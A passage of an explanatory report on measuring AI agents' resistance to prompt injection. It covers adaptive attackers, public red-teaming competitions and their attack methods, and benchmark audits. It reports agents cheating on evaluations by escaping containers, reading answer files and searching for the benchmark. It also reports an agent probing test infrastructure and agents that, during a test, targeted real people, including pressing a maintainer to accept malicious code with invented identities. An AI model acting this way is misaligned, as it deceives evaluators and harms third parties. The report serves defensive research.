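| 37 mixed scenarios | 1,804 competition attacks | 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not given |
| 40 coding scenarios | Shade | 200 | 9.26% of tries, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of tries, 18 scenarios |
| The same 40 | A stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% of tries, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of tries, 36 scenarios |
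| 14 computer-use scenarios | Shade | 200 | 0.07% of tries, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of tries, 2 scenarios |
| 110 browser scenarios | Attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% of tries, 10 scenarios | None |

These attack success rates are all for one model, and they range from zero to 57%. Even within a row, the result depends on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. With safeguards on, the stronger Shade succeeded in about one in eight attempts, but it eventually got through in 36 of 40 scenarios. The scenario figure matters more if an attacker can try 200 times.

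The choice of attacker can reverse which of two models looks safer. With no safeguards in place, the first version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of tries against Claude Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. The stronger version succeeded in 90.93% of tries against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average attack success rate of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, from an August 2026 update to the system card. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports the figure that OpenAI published for the newer GPT-6 Sol in October, which implies a failure rate of 2.87%. If OpenAI kept the test the same, the newer model is somewhat more robust. Comparing 2.87% with the 9.26% and 1.0% reported for Fable 5.1 doesn't show which model is safer, because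 the companies used different scenarios and different attackers.

The number of tries alone can make a large difference to an attack's success rate. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that, without safeguards, attacks on computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries.

It can also be unclear which model a test measures. When one of Anthropic's filters flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly about hacking or biology, an older model answers instead. In the test with the stronger Shade, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was among them. Customers get the same substitution, so it makes sense to include it in the score, but the 56.87% then mostly measures Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests with no successful attacks, though the filters may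 have diverted the more dangerous requests away from it.

Scores from the same company can also differ between documents. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of Anthropic's June system card, gives 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. The September card gives 9.70% for Fable 5 in coding, also with 200 attempts. Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 for 99% of the requests in the September test, which may explain part of the increase. It can't easily explain all of it, because the June card gave Opus 4.8 only 2.09%.

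The competition attacks are the only test in the September card that uses the same attacks on rival companies' models. The chance that an attack succeeded within 15 tries was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most of the other companies' models. This is much better evidence for a comparison, especially since Gray Swan ran the test, but it has two weaknesses. Anthropic believes that Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Gray Swan also used a fixed set of attacks, picking those that transferred well between models. Models that were targets in the competitions tend to score worse because people wrote attacks specifically for them, so Anthropic leaves them out of its results. The remaining scores are for models that no one in the competitions had a chance to study.

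### What zero successes rule out

With all safeguards on, no browser attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in any of the 110 scenarios. A small success rate would often produce the same result, so this does not establish that the rate is zero.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

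$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Zero successes in 300 attempts therefore still allow a true rate of 1%. A tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a successful attack to lower the bound to one in ten thousand. If the true rate is 1%, an attacker who makes another 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

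For the browser test, 110 clean scenarios give a bound of about 2.7%. The formula assumes independent attempts, and CAISI's 25 tries showed how strongly repeated attempts at the same case resemble one another. It would therefore be a mistake to count the ten attempts in each scenario separately, which would give $n = 1{,}100$ and a bound of 0.27%.

Even a correct bound measures the wrong quantity when an attacker chooses the attack. Let $s(a)$ be the probability that attack $a$ works. Testing a random sample of attacks estimates the average of $s(a)$ over the collection it was drawn from. An attacker looks for the *largest* $s(a)$, and the average gives very little information about it.

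Suppose there are a million possible hostile emails, of which 50 always make the agent pay out. A tester who draws 300 at random will find none of the 50 about 98.5% of the time, and will correctly report that the average success rate is probably below 1%. The true rate is 0.005%. But a fraudster who gets any feedback can start from an email that nearly worked, instead of drawing at random, and keep changing it until they reach one of the 50, which will then work every time until someone notices.

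The first Shade attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 0.3% of coding attempts, with the model's reasoning mode on and no added safeguards. A stronger attacker, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on a wider range of attacks, succeeded in 19.47% of attempts on the same scenarios. The security company PromptArmor, which has an interest in finding successful attacks, says that its November 2026 benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have produced them against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model's clean scores on earlier tests did not show that it would withstand a different one.

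Running more trials does not fix this, because it does not add the attacks missing from the sample. Nasr and colleagues conclude that experiments can never prove a defence robust, only show that strong attempts to break it failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly acknowledges that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

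### Defences that have held so far

A few results have survived a fairly serious attempt to break them. The best in Anthropic's card is probably the computer-use result, where Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1. Gray Swan had optimised Shade on the test scenarios, an advantage most real attackers would lack. But there were only 14 scenarios, and there was no stronger version of Shade for this setting.

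The clean browser result is weaker evidence than it looks, because its attacks came from tests against Opus 4.7, an older model, and nobody rewrote them for Fable 5.1 or for the safeguards. This fixed set of attacks was still a good one, since it succeeded in 10 of the 110 scenarios when the safeguards were off. With the safeguards on, one detector inspects what comes in through the tools and a second blocks dangerous outgoing actions. An attack has to get past both, but Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of detectors when they attacked them directly.

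The 2024 defence that restricted the agent's tools is more likely to last, at least in some cases. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox and the agent commits to the reading tool before it opens any email, no wording in an email can make it send one, because it no longer has the sending tool. The defence doesn't help when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this was true in 17% of their test cases. The refund agent has the same problem, since it can't do its job without being able to pay.

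### Why fixed tests are still worth running

Fixed tests are still useful, partly because they take little computation. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known gradient attack takes 500 steps to optimise a string of only 20 tokens, with 512 queries to the model at each step. That is 256,000 queries for a single attack, whereas the original AgentDojo takes 629 runs of the agent. A small company could afford to repeat AgentDojo whenever it changes its prompt, tools or model.

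Fixed tests are also repeatable, so they are good at catching regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. Suppose six of the 629 attacks succeed before a model upgrade and 25 succeed after it. The attacks are the same, so the agent must have become worse at resisting them, and the shop can examine each new failure. An adaptive test is less suited to this because its attacker changes too. Fable 5.1's coding score went from 9% to 57% after Gray Swan improved Shade, although the model was the same. If a tester keeps the attacker unchanged to get comparable numbers, the test gradually becomes a fixed one.

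Holding the attack constant also lets researchers find out why it works. In the 2024 experiments, addressing GPT-4o or its user by the wrong name cut the attack's success rate from about 46% to about 23%, a difference that shows up only if the rest of the text stays the same. With a constant attack, researchers can also compare many models under equal conditions. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through AgentDojo's four environments with the same scoring rules.

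A bad result on a fixed test is also far more informative than a good one. If a two-year-old attack from a public list still gets a $400 refund, the shop has learned, without hiring anyone, that its agent is insecure. A good result shows only that the agent resists the attacks in the test, so a cautious shop would then pay someone to write new ones.

A fixed test is the right way to measure how often a safeguard blocks legitimate work, though, because customers with broken kettles don't study the agent's filters and reword their complaints to set them off. A representative sample of ordinary emails therefore gives a fair estimate of that rate, and the $3/n$ bound largely applies as long as customers' habits don't change. *StepGuard* (2026) proposes a guard model that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, and measures both usefulness and attack success on AgentDojo. It also uses AgentDyn,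 a newer benchmark in which text from third parties often contains *helpful* instructions, so a guard that blocks every instruction loses points for usefulness.

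## Public attack competitions: what many human attackers find

An adaptive attack depends on the inventiveness of the people or program behind it, so public competitions widen the search by paying many people to attack agents in simulated environments, usually without telling them which model they are attacking. Gray Swan, the company behind the Shade attacker, has published detailed results from two large competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming challenge, in which participants could use any method to make an agent break its rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which allowed only attacks hidden in content the agent reads.

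| | Agent Red Teaming challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Held | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Three weeks; paper in March 2026 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588, without duplicates |
| Successful attacks | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success per attempt, by model | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
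| Attacks in the resulting benchmark | 4,700 | 2,679 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

### Breaking an agent's rules by any route

Each scenario in the 2025 challenge gave an agent a job, some simulated tools and a set of rules, and asked participants to cause a specific harmful result. One agent was a medical clerk with a rule never to look up any patient except the current user, and participants had to obtain someone else's records. Another sold insulin under a legal price limit of $35 a vial, and participants had to make it sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more each. The clerk's rule is verifiable in Hong and colleagues' sense, since the tool calls show whether the agent followed it. An automated judge scored each attack, and experts at the UK AI Security Institute, the main sponsor, decided appeals.

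Every model failed in every scenario at least once. Gray Swan's (2025) leaderboard ranges from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode, at 1.47%, to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, at 6.49%. Seven of the 22 models appear under code names because their developers asked to stay anonymous.

These averages understate what a skilled attacker could do. The top five participants tied at 924 unique breaks each. If a unique break means one scenario on one model, the maximum score was 968, so these five succeeded on nearly every combination of scenario and model.

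Attacks planted in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The combined average is 12.7%, but no model on the leaderboard exceeds 6.49%, so the leaderboard must use a different denominator. The two types of attack also came from different scenarios, which may explain part of the gap between their success rates. Even so, the result is worrying for the refund agent, because its job is to read what strangers send.

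Zou and colleagues then built a benchmark by filtering the successful attacks with a stricter judge and keeping up to five for each pair of model and scenario. They ran it on 19 models, including two that were not in the challenge. With one attack per scenario, the agents broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten, most models broke them in nearly every scenario.

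### Hiding the attack from the user

The second competition added a condition that earlier tests had mostly left out. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. Dziemian and colleagues reason that users see the final answer but seldom read through a long log of tool calls.

1. The organisers write the start of a conversation in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The assistant has already called its email tool, and the result includes a marketing email with a gap in its text.
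2. The participant reads this conversation and learns the exact tool call to aim for, which here marks an email about a contract deadline as read. The participant can see which tools the agent has used so far, but not their full definitions.
3. The participant fills the gap and can change nothing else.
4. The model takes over for one turn. It may make several tool calls before it writes its answer to the user.
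5. The participant reads the result, then either revises the text or submits it for judging.

Two judges score a submission. The tool judge is ordinary code that compares the agent's actions with the target action. The prompt judge is a language model that scores the agent's visible answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7 on each. Concealment is always one of the criteria, so an answer fails if it mentions suspicious text or asks whether to go ahead. Some scenarios also require a false explanation, such as presenting a destructive command as routine maintenance. The prompt judge never sees the attacker's text, which should prevent the attack from hijacking the judge.

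In 32 scenarios, an attack had to satisfy both judges. Seven scenarios used only the tool judge, and two used only the prompt judge. The pass mark was based on experience in earlier competitions and was not tuned on this data.

### Three per cent or thirteen

Participants submitted 67,634 attempts for judging, only about a quarter of those they made. The 8,648 successes are 12.8% of submissions, or 3.2% of all attempts. The paper's success rates for each model are percentages of all attempts. Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%.

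The concealment rule lowers these numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer satisfied the prompt judge in about 53% of those cases, for an overall rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5's answer satisfied the judge in only about 24% of such cases, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The rate of harmful actions matters more to the shop, because a $400 refund is gone even if the agent's closing message mentions it.

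The attack success rate also varied with the agent's job. It was 4.8% for agents using tools such as email or shopping, 3.1% for agents operating a screen, and 2.5% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may look more like the examples developers use in safety training. If so, the simulated office tasks may exaggerate the danger somewhat.

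### What repeated attempts add up to

Even a rate of 0.5% adds up over repeated tries, as with the fraudster who sends a hundred emails. In general, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For 100 attempts at 0.5%, this is $1-0.995^{100}$, or about 39%. For ten attempts at 8.5%, it is already about 59%.

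The attempts were almost certainly not independent. As in CAISI's tests, some scenarios were much harder than others, and Opus 4.5 failed in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If participants spread their attempts evenly across scenarios, and the failures were split equally among those 13, its failure rate would be about 1.4% per attempt in those scenarios and zero in the rest. The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds would then be 76% in a vulnerable scenario, but only about 27% when averaged over all 37, well below the 39% from the formula.

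Learning has the opposite effect, because attackers revise what failed and reuse what worked. When the organisers re-ran successful attacks on the same model, many failed, but at least half of the attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again. An attack with a 50% chance of success per attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) concludes that more effort always produced more successful attacks. The total did rise with effort, but it may include many versions of the same idea, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and a text with one changed comma would have counted as new. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research into this problem, in which training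 on more attacks left agents *easier* to hijack. The 8,648 successes therefore show how often models failed but not how many different weaknesses they have.

### Attacks that work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that work on one model also work on others. They took up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, then ran the resulting 2,679 attacks on all 13 models in the competition and two others. The share that worked was 2.5% on Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 16% on Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. These rates are mostly far above those in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked at least once.

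Attacks transferred much better from robust models to weak ones than in the other direction. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, whereas almost none of the 276 that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker targeting many companies would therefore do best to practise on the most robust model available. The exact percentages are less certain, since a rate of 44% on 44 attacks has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and some of the 44 may be one person's variations on the same attack.

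The mix of attacks also affects each model's overall score. The set contains 344 attacks that had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, so a low score mainly shows resistance to attacks that people found on weaker models.

The 2025 challenge produced the same pattern. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the challenge's results, Zou puts transfer between models at 15% to 50%. Some attacks also carried over between jobs. In the second competition, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts telling the agent that it was inside a simulation and presenting a fake control panel. These texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

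Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a similar result from a competition the company ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Among the 1,433 winning attacks, a fake approval from a vice-president fooled an expenses agent, and the same trick made a supply agent multiply an industrial order by 50. The kettle email also used this trick, with a forged approval from a manager.

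### Capable models are not reliably safer

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but the result was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the data are compatible with either a strong protective effect of capability or no effect.

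A shop can't choose a secure model from a capability ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. In the 2025 challenge, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 resisted attacks no better than GPT-4o (2.58% succeeded, against 2.41%), although Zou and colleagues describe it as about ten times larger. Within the Claude 4.5 family, however, the attack success rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. The developer's training methods probably affect robustness more than general ability does.

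### Competition conditions and a real inbox

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because the participants knew so much about the systems they were attacking. A fraudster who writes to the shop can't see the agent's conversation and probably doesn't know the name of its refund tool. The organisers also disabled reasoning on every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and asked vendors to switch off their filters.

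The effect of reasoning is uncertain. In the transfer tests, 30% of attacks worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it. In the 2025 challenge, reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly, but OpenAI's o3-mini did a little worse at a higher reasoning setting.

"Upper bound" is still too strong, because other conditions made attacks harder. The attackers had only one turn, so they could not win the agent's trust over several emails or plant a false note in its memory. They also had to hide the attack. The prize money came to less than $5 per successful attack, so a criminal group that expected to steal much more could afford a longer search.

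The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and everyone could choose which models and scenarios to attack, so a few people's habits could have shifted the results. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the attack success rates, because most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often against models that faced more attackers.

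### Later rounds

The models in both competitions date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them. Gray Swan planned to update the benchmark every quarter through new competitions. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that a larger competition on indirect injection opened on 20 October 2026. It offered $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until 2 November.

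Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that every model in the public contests now has its guardrails on. This makes the test more like the products customers use, but readers can't infer a trend by comparing the new success rates with earlier ones. He added that attacks on agents now take more technical skill, and that fewer people are both able and willing to attempt them. The best performer on the original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking models. If success rates fall in future rounds, a shortage of good attackers may be part of the reason.

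Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for another competition, held from 16 to 27 November 2026 with 24 models. The share of attack attempts that succeeded still varied widely by model, from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Developers are also trying to automate red-teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes current methods as a bottleneck that does not scale, and introduces a model trained to find attacks.

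### Who may see the attacks

Gray Swan published the scenarios and the judging system from the second competition, so anyone can write new attacks and score them. It withheld nearly all of the successful attacks, releasing only 95 that worked on Qwen3 VL but not on any closed model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI received all of the attacks. Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark for them.

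There are good reasons for this caution. The attacks worked on models in commercial use, and developers can't quickly patch a model's tendency to follow planted instructions. The 44 that beat Opus 4.5 would be especially useful to criminals because they work on so many other models. Published attacks can also end up in training data, after which a good score may show only that a model has learned those particular texts.

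But withholding the attacks prevents outsiders from examining the prompt judge's decisions, counting the near-duplicates or repeating the transfer tests. The 95 public attacks are a poor substitute. Gray Swan chose them because they do not transfer to closed models, so stopping all 95 is only weak evidence that a defence works.

Independent checking matters here because many of those involved have a stake in the results. Gray Swan sells protection for agents. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models came out best, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. The design guarded against favouritism by hiding the models' names and shuffling their order for each participant. CAISI contributed to the analysis methods and will use the data in its own measurements, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. It could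 therefore check the findings, but everyone else has to trust the few organisations with access to the data.

Other organisers have been more open. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) presents the results of a Microsoft competition as a dataset intended to support research on structural defences. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) describes how a prize-winning team tried HTML code to get past a defence that would have caught more obvious markers. Gray Swan has also changed its practice. After the 2025 challenge, it gave the sponsoring developers the full set of attacks, including those on their rivals' models.

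Secrecy may also protect users less than it seems to, because the participants still have the attacks they wrote and the paper lists 27 strategies with shortened examples. One compromise would be to publish attacks once the models they beat are out of service, much as security researchers wait for a vendor to fix a software flaw before publishing it. Some risk would remain because an attack that beat a robust old model might work on a weaker one still in use. Giving the data to vetted outside researchers would be safer. Gray Swan already has a similar arrangement for its private contests, in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements before attacking models that sometimes have no guardrails.

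## Audits of the benchmarks themselves

Each of these success rates comes from a program that set up and scored the test, and that program can be wrong. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks, Rieck and Sadeghi argue that a security benchmark is a system under attack. An agent that is good at finding weaknesses may find them in the test, so a high score could mean the agent exploited the benchmark without doing the task.

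The audits mainly cover benchmarks of hacking skill, which measure how well an agent breaks into other systems. Cybench, for example, has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and CyberGym requires agents to reproduce 1,507 known software flaws. AgentDojo instead measures how well an agent withstands an attack, which is what matters to the shop. Most audits have looked at benchmarks of hacking, coding or office work, so not all of their findings apply to the refund agent.

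### Breaking the test instead of the target

Abdelnabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictional benchmark called BrokenBench. It gives an agent several programs, each with a known flaw, inside containers (sealed-off compartments of a computer). The agent has to name the type of flaw, find the function that contains it and write a working attack. The answers are on the host machine, outside the containers. In the story, the agent notices that it can reach the software that manages the containers. It uses that software to start a container with more privileges, reads the answers and gets full marks without examining any of the programs.

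The test environment therefore has to be more secure than the target. If the target is a well-checked cryptographic library and the benchmark runs on an ordinary Linux machine, escaping from the container may be easier than breaking the library. Most benchmarks rely on the model's training to keep it on the intended task, which is a poor safeguard when the task is to think like an attacker.

Abdelnabi and colleagues cite as their main evidence an audit led by Hao Wang at the University of California, Berkeley, which reported exploits that worked on 100% of tasks in some well-known agent benchmarks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that automates this kind of audit. BenchJack directs a coding agent to work out how a benchmark runs and calculates scores, search it for eight classes of flaw, and write an exploit that gets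 the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model under test.

The team ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks with a total of 8,614 tasks, covering coding, web browsing, desktop use and similar work. It got near-perfect scores on nine. It also reported 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. A single flaw that affects every task can be enough to produce a near-perfect score. For example, in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix, the scorer relies on test results from an environment that the agent's submission can alter.

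Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent patch the benchmarks. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack looked for new ones, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of patching brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Several of the other benchmarks run the agent and the scorer in the same environment, which a patch can't change. The zeros don't prove that WebArena and OSWorld are free of exploits, because BenchJack may have missed some, just as an attack test can miss flaws in an agent.

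The obvious remedy is to isolate the agent by keeping the answers and the scorer on a separate machine and accepting only the agent's result. This may require rebuilding the benchmark, and it can make the test less realistic because people who do such work look things up online. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline but lets agents install software and visit approved sites in its hacking tests.

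Canaries are an easier addition and take almost no work to plant. A canary is a random value hidden where an honest solver has no reason to look. If the agent reproduces it, the tester knows that the agent reached a forbidden place and can discard the score. But an agent that reads the answer file and copies out only the answers would not reproduce a canary stored beside them, so the canary's absence from the output is weak evidence of honesty.

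Abdelnabi and colleagues also suggest giving an agent a budget to try to cheat. If it can't break the test environment with, say, $10,000, and honest agents solve the tasks for less, then the scores probably reflect skill. They admit this is no guarantee. Testers would have to repeat this as models improve, since an exploit that costs $10,000 to find this year might cost $500 next year.

### How often agents take the shortcut

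Agents sometimes cheat in ordinary tests too, where, unlike BenchJack, they have no instruction to find exploits. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes CAISI's search of its old test logs for cheating, defined as solving a task in a way that subverts the measurement. Cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of the logs for Cybench, a similar share for SWE-bench Verified, and 4.8% for an internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit a particular known flaw. In the CVE-Bench cases, agents caused the required damage without exploiting that flaw, for example by overwhelming the server with data, and the scorer checked only that the damage had occurred.

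Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. CAISI found that every model it examined had tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested five newer models on hacking tasks. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI counted attempts, whereas CAISI counted successes, so the difference from CAISI's 0.3% doesn't show that cheating has increased. AISI also found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and suspects that the details of training matter more.

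A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure.

BrowseComp is a benchmark that asks agents to find obscure facts online. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe agents that processed about 30 million tokens, then began to recognise that they were being tested and searched the web for the benchmark itself. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic corrected its published scores in March 2026. In the multi-agent version of the test, an improved review flagged 11 answers that the agents had reached by unintended means. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and re-ran those questions, and the agents still answered eight correctly. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

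That episode, though rather alarming, changed the score by only a quarter of a percentage point. Other cases have had a much larger effect. Wang and colleagues mention IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the real fixes in the project's stored history, and would have scored about 61% without those answers.

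### Scores that are wrong without any cheating

A benchmark can also mislead when the agent behaves well. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill in question. Outcome validity means that the scorer records a success if and only if the agent solved the task. The team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found task validity problems in seven, outcome validity problems in seven, and reporting gaps in all ten. They also ran experiments to measure how much some of the errors changed the scores, and used the checklist to correct an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench.

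| Benchmark | Error | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Some requests are impossible, and doing nothing counts as handling them correctly | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| KernelBench (fast code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | 31 points too high |
| WebArena (web browsing) | The scorer accepts padded answers and some empty ones | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
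| OSWorld (tasks in the Chrome browser) | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | The scorer looked for signs of an attack without checking that it had worked, and one target had a shortcut | 33 points too high |

The do-nothing agent beat a real agent based on GPT-4o, which solved 35% of the airline tasks.

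AgentDojo's utility rates guard against this error, but its measure of utility under attack can make an agent look worse than it is. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that in the bank task where the user asks the agent to pay a saved bill, the planted text can replace the contents of the bill. An agent that ignores the attack still can't pay, because it can't see the amount or the recipient.

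### Tests that go out of date

BrokenBench, a fictional benchmark released in 2024, tests models on flaws from real open-source projects. By 2026, the projects have fixed most of the flaws and people have published detailed explanations of them. A model trained in 2026 scores much higher because its training data includes those explanations. The benchmark also contains none of the flaws that have become common since its release.

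Security researchers have relied on outdated benchmarks before. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite datasets from the 1990s for detecting network intrusions, which stayed in wide use for more than a decade although they were obsolete within two years. They also suspect that a model can improve its score by learning a benchmark's format, even if it has never seen the questions. If they are right, keeping the questions out of the training data won't be enough to prevent inflated scores.

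A benchmark's age can raise or lower scores, so a fixed discount cannot correct for it. Age would raise scores on BrokenBench, and it lowered them on OSWorld's Chrome tasks.

The natural remedy is to refresh the tasks. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people's shopping does. Organisers could hold a new round every few months or build tasks from newly disclosed flaws. For prompt injection, public competitions already supply fresh attacks. But changing the tasks makes scores harder to compare over time. If an agent scores 80% one year and 70% the next, it might have become worse or the tasks might have become harder. Keeping a stable set of tasks alongside the new ones helps, though the stable set will become outdated.

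Having agents write the new tasks would be cheaper than paying experts, but the benchmark would leave out any flaws that both the agent writing the tasks and the agent being tested miss.

A live target, meaning a system in real use, can't go out of date. Companies already invite attacks on their live systems through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. However, nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions, and real people can get hurt.

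In July 2026, AISI ran a simulated hacking challenge 122 times, with internet access switched on to make the test realistic. AISI had not chosen a live target, but its *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took action against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI paused its riskiest tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume around the start of October, after staff tightened the network controls and added live monitoring.

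### The same agent on another run

Abdelnabi and colleagues call their third problem runtime uncertainty. An agent's choices are partly random, and an early difference can lead two runs in quite different directions. The code an agent writes as it works may also confuse the result. In their example, an agent on BrokenBench writes a testing program that crashes because of a bug. The scorer treats the crash as a flaw in the target and gives the agent credit for finding it, although the only flaw was in the agent's own code.

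Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' scores vary by chance, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two kinds of scaffolding. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even when the models' sampling was as predictable as possible. They conclude that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

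The remedy is to run the test several times, and the cost is easy to work out. To detect a true difference of $\delta$ points between two agents whose scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ from run to run, a tester needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 1.5^2}{2^2} \approx 9$$

runs of the whole benchmark for each agent. (The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.) For a two-point difference on 500 tasks, this comes to about 9,000 attempts in place of 1,000.

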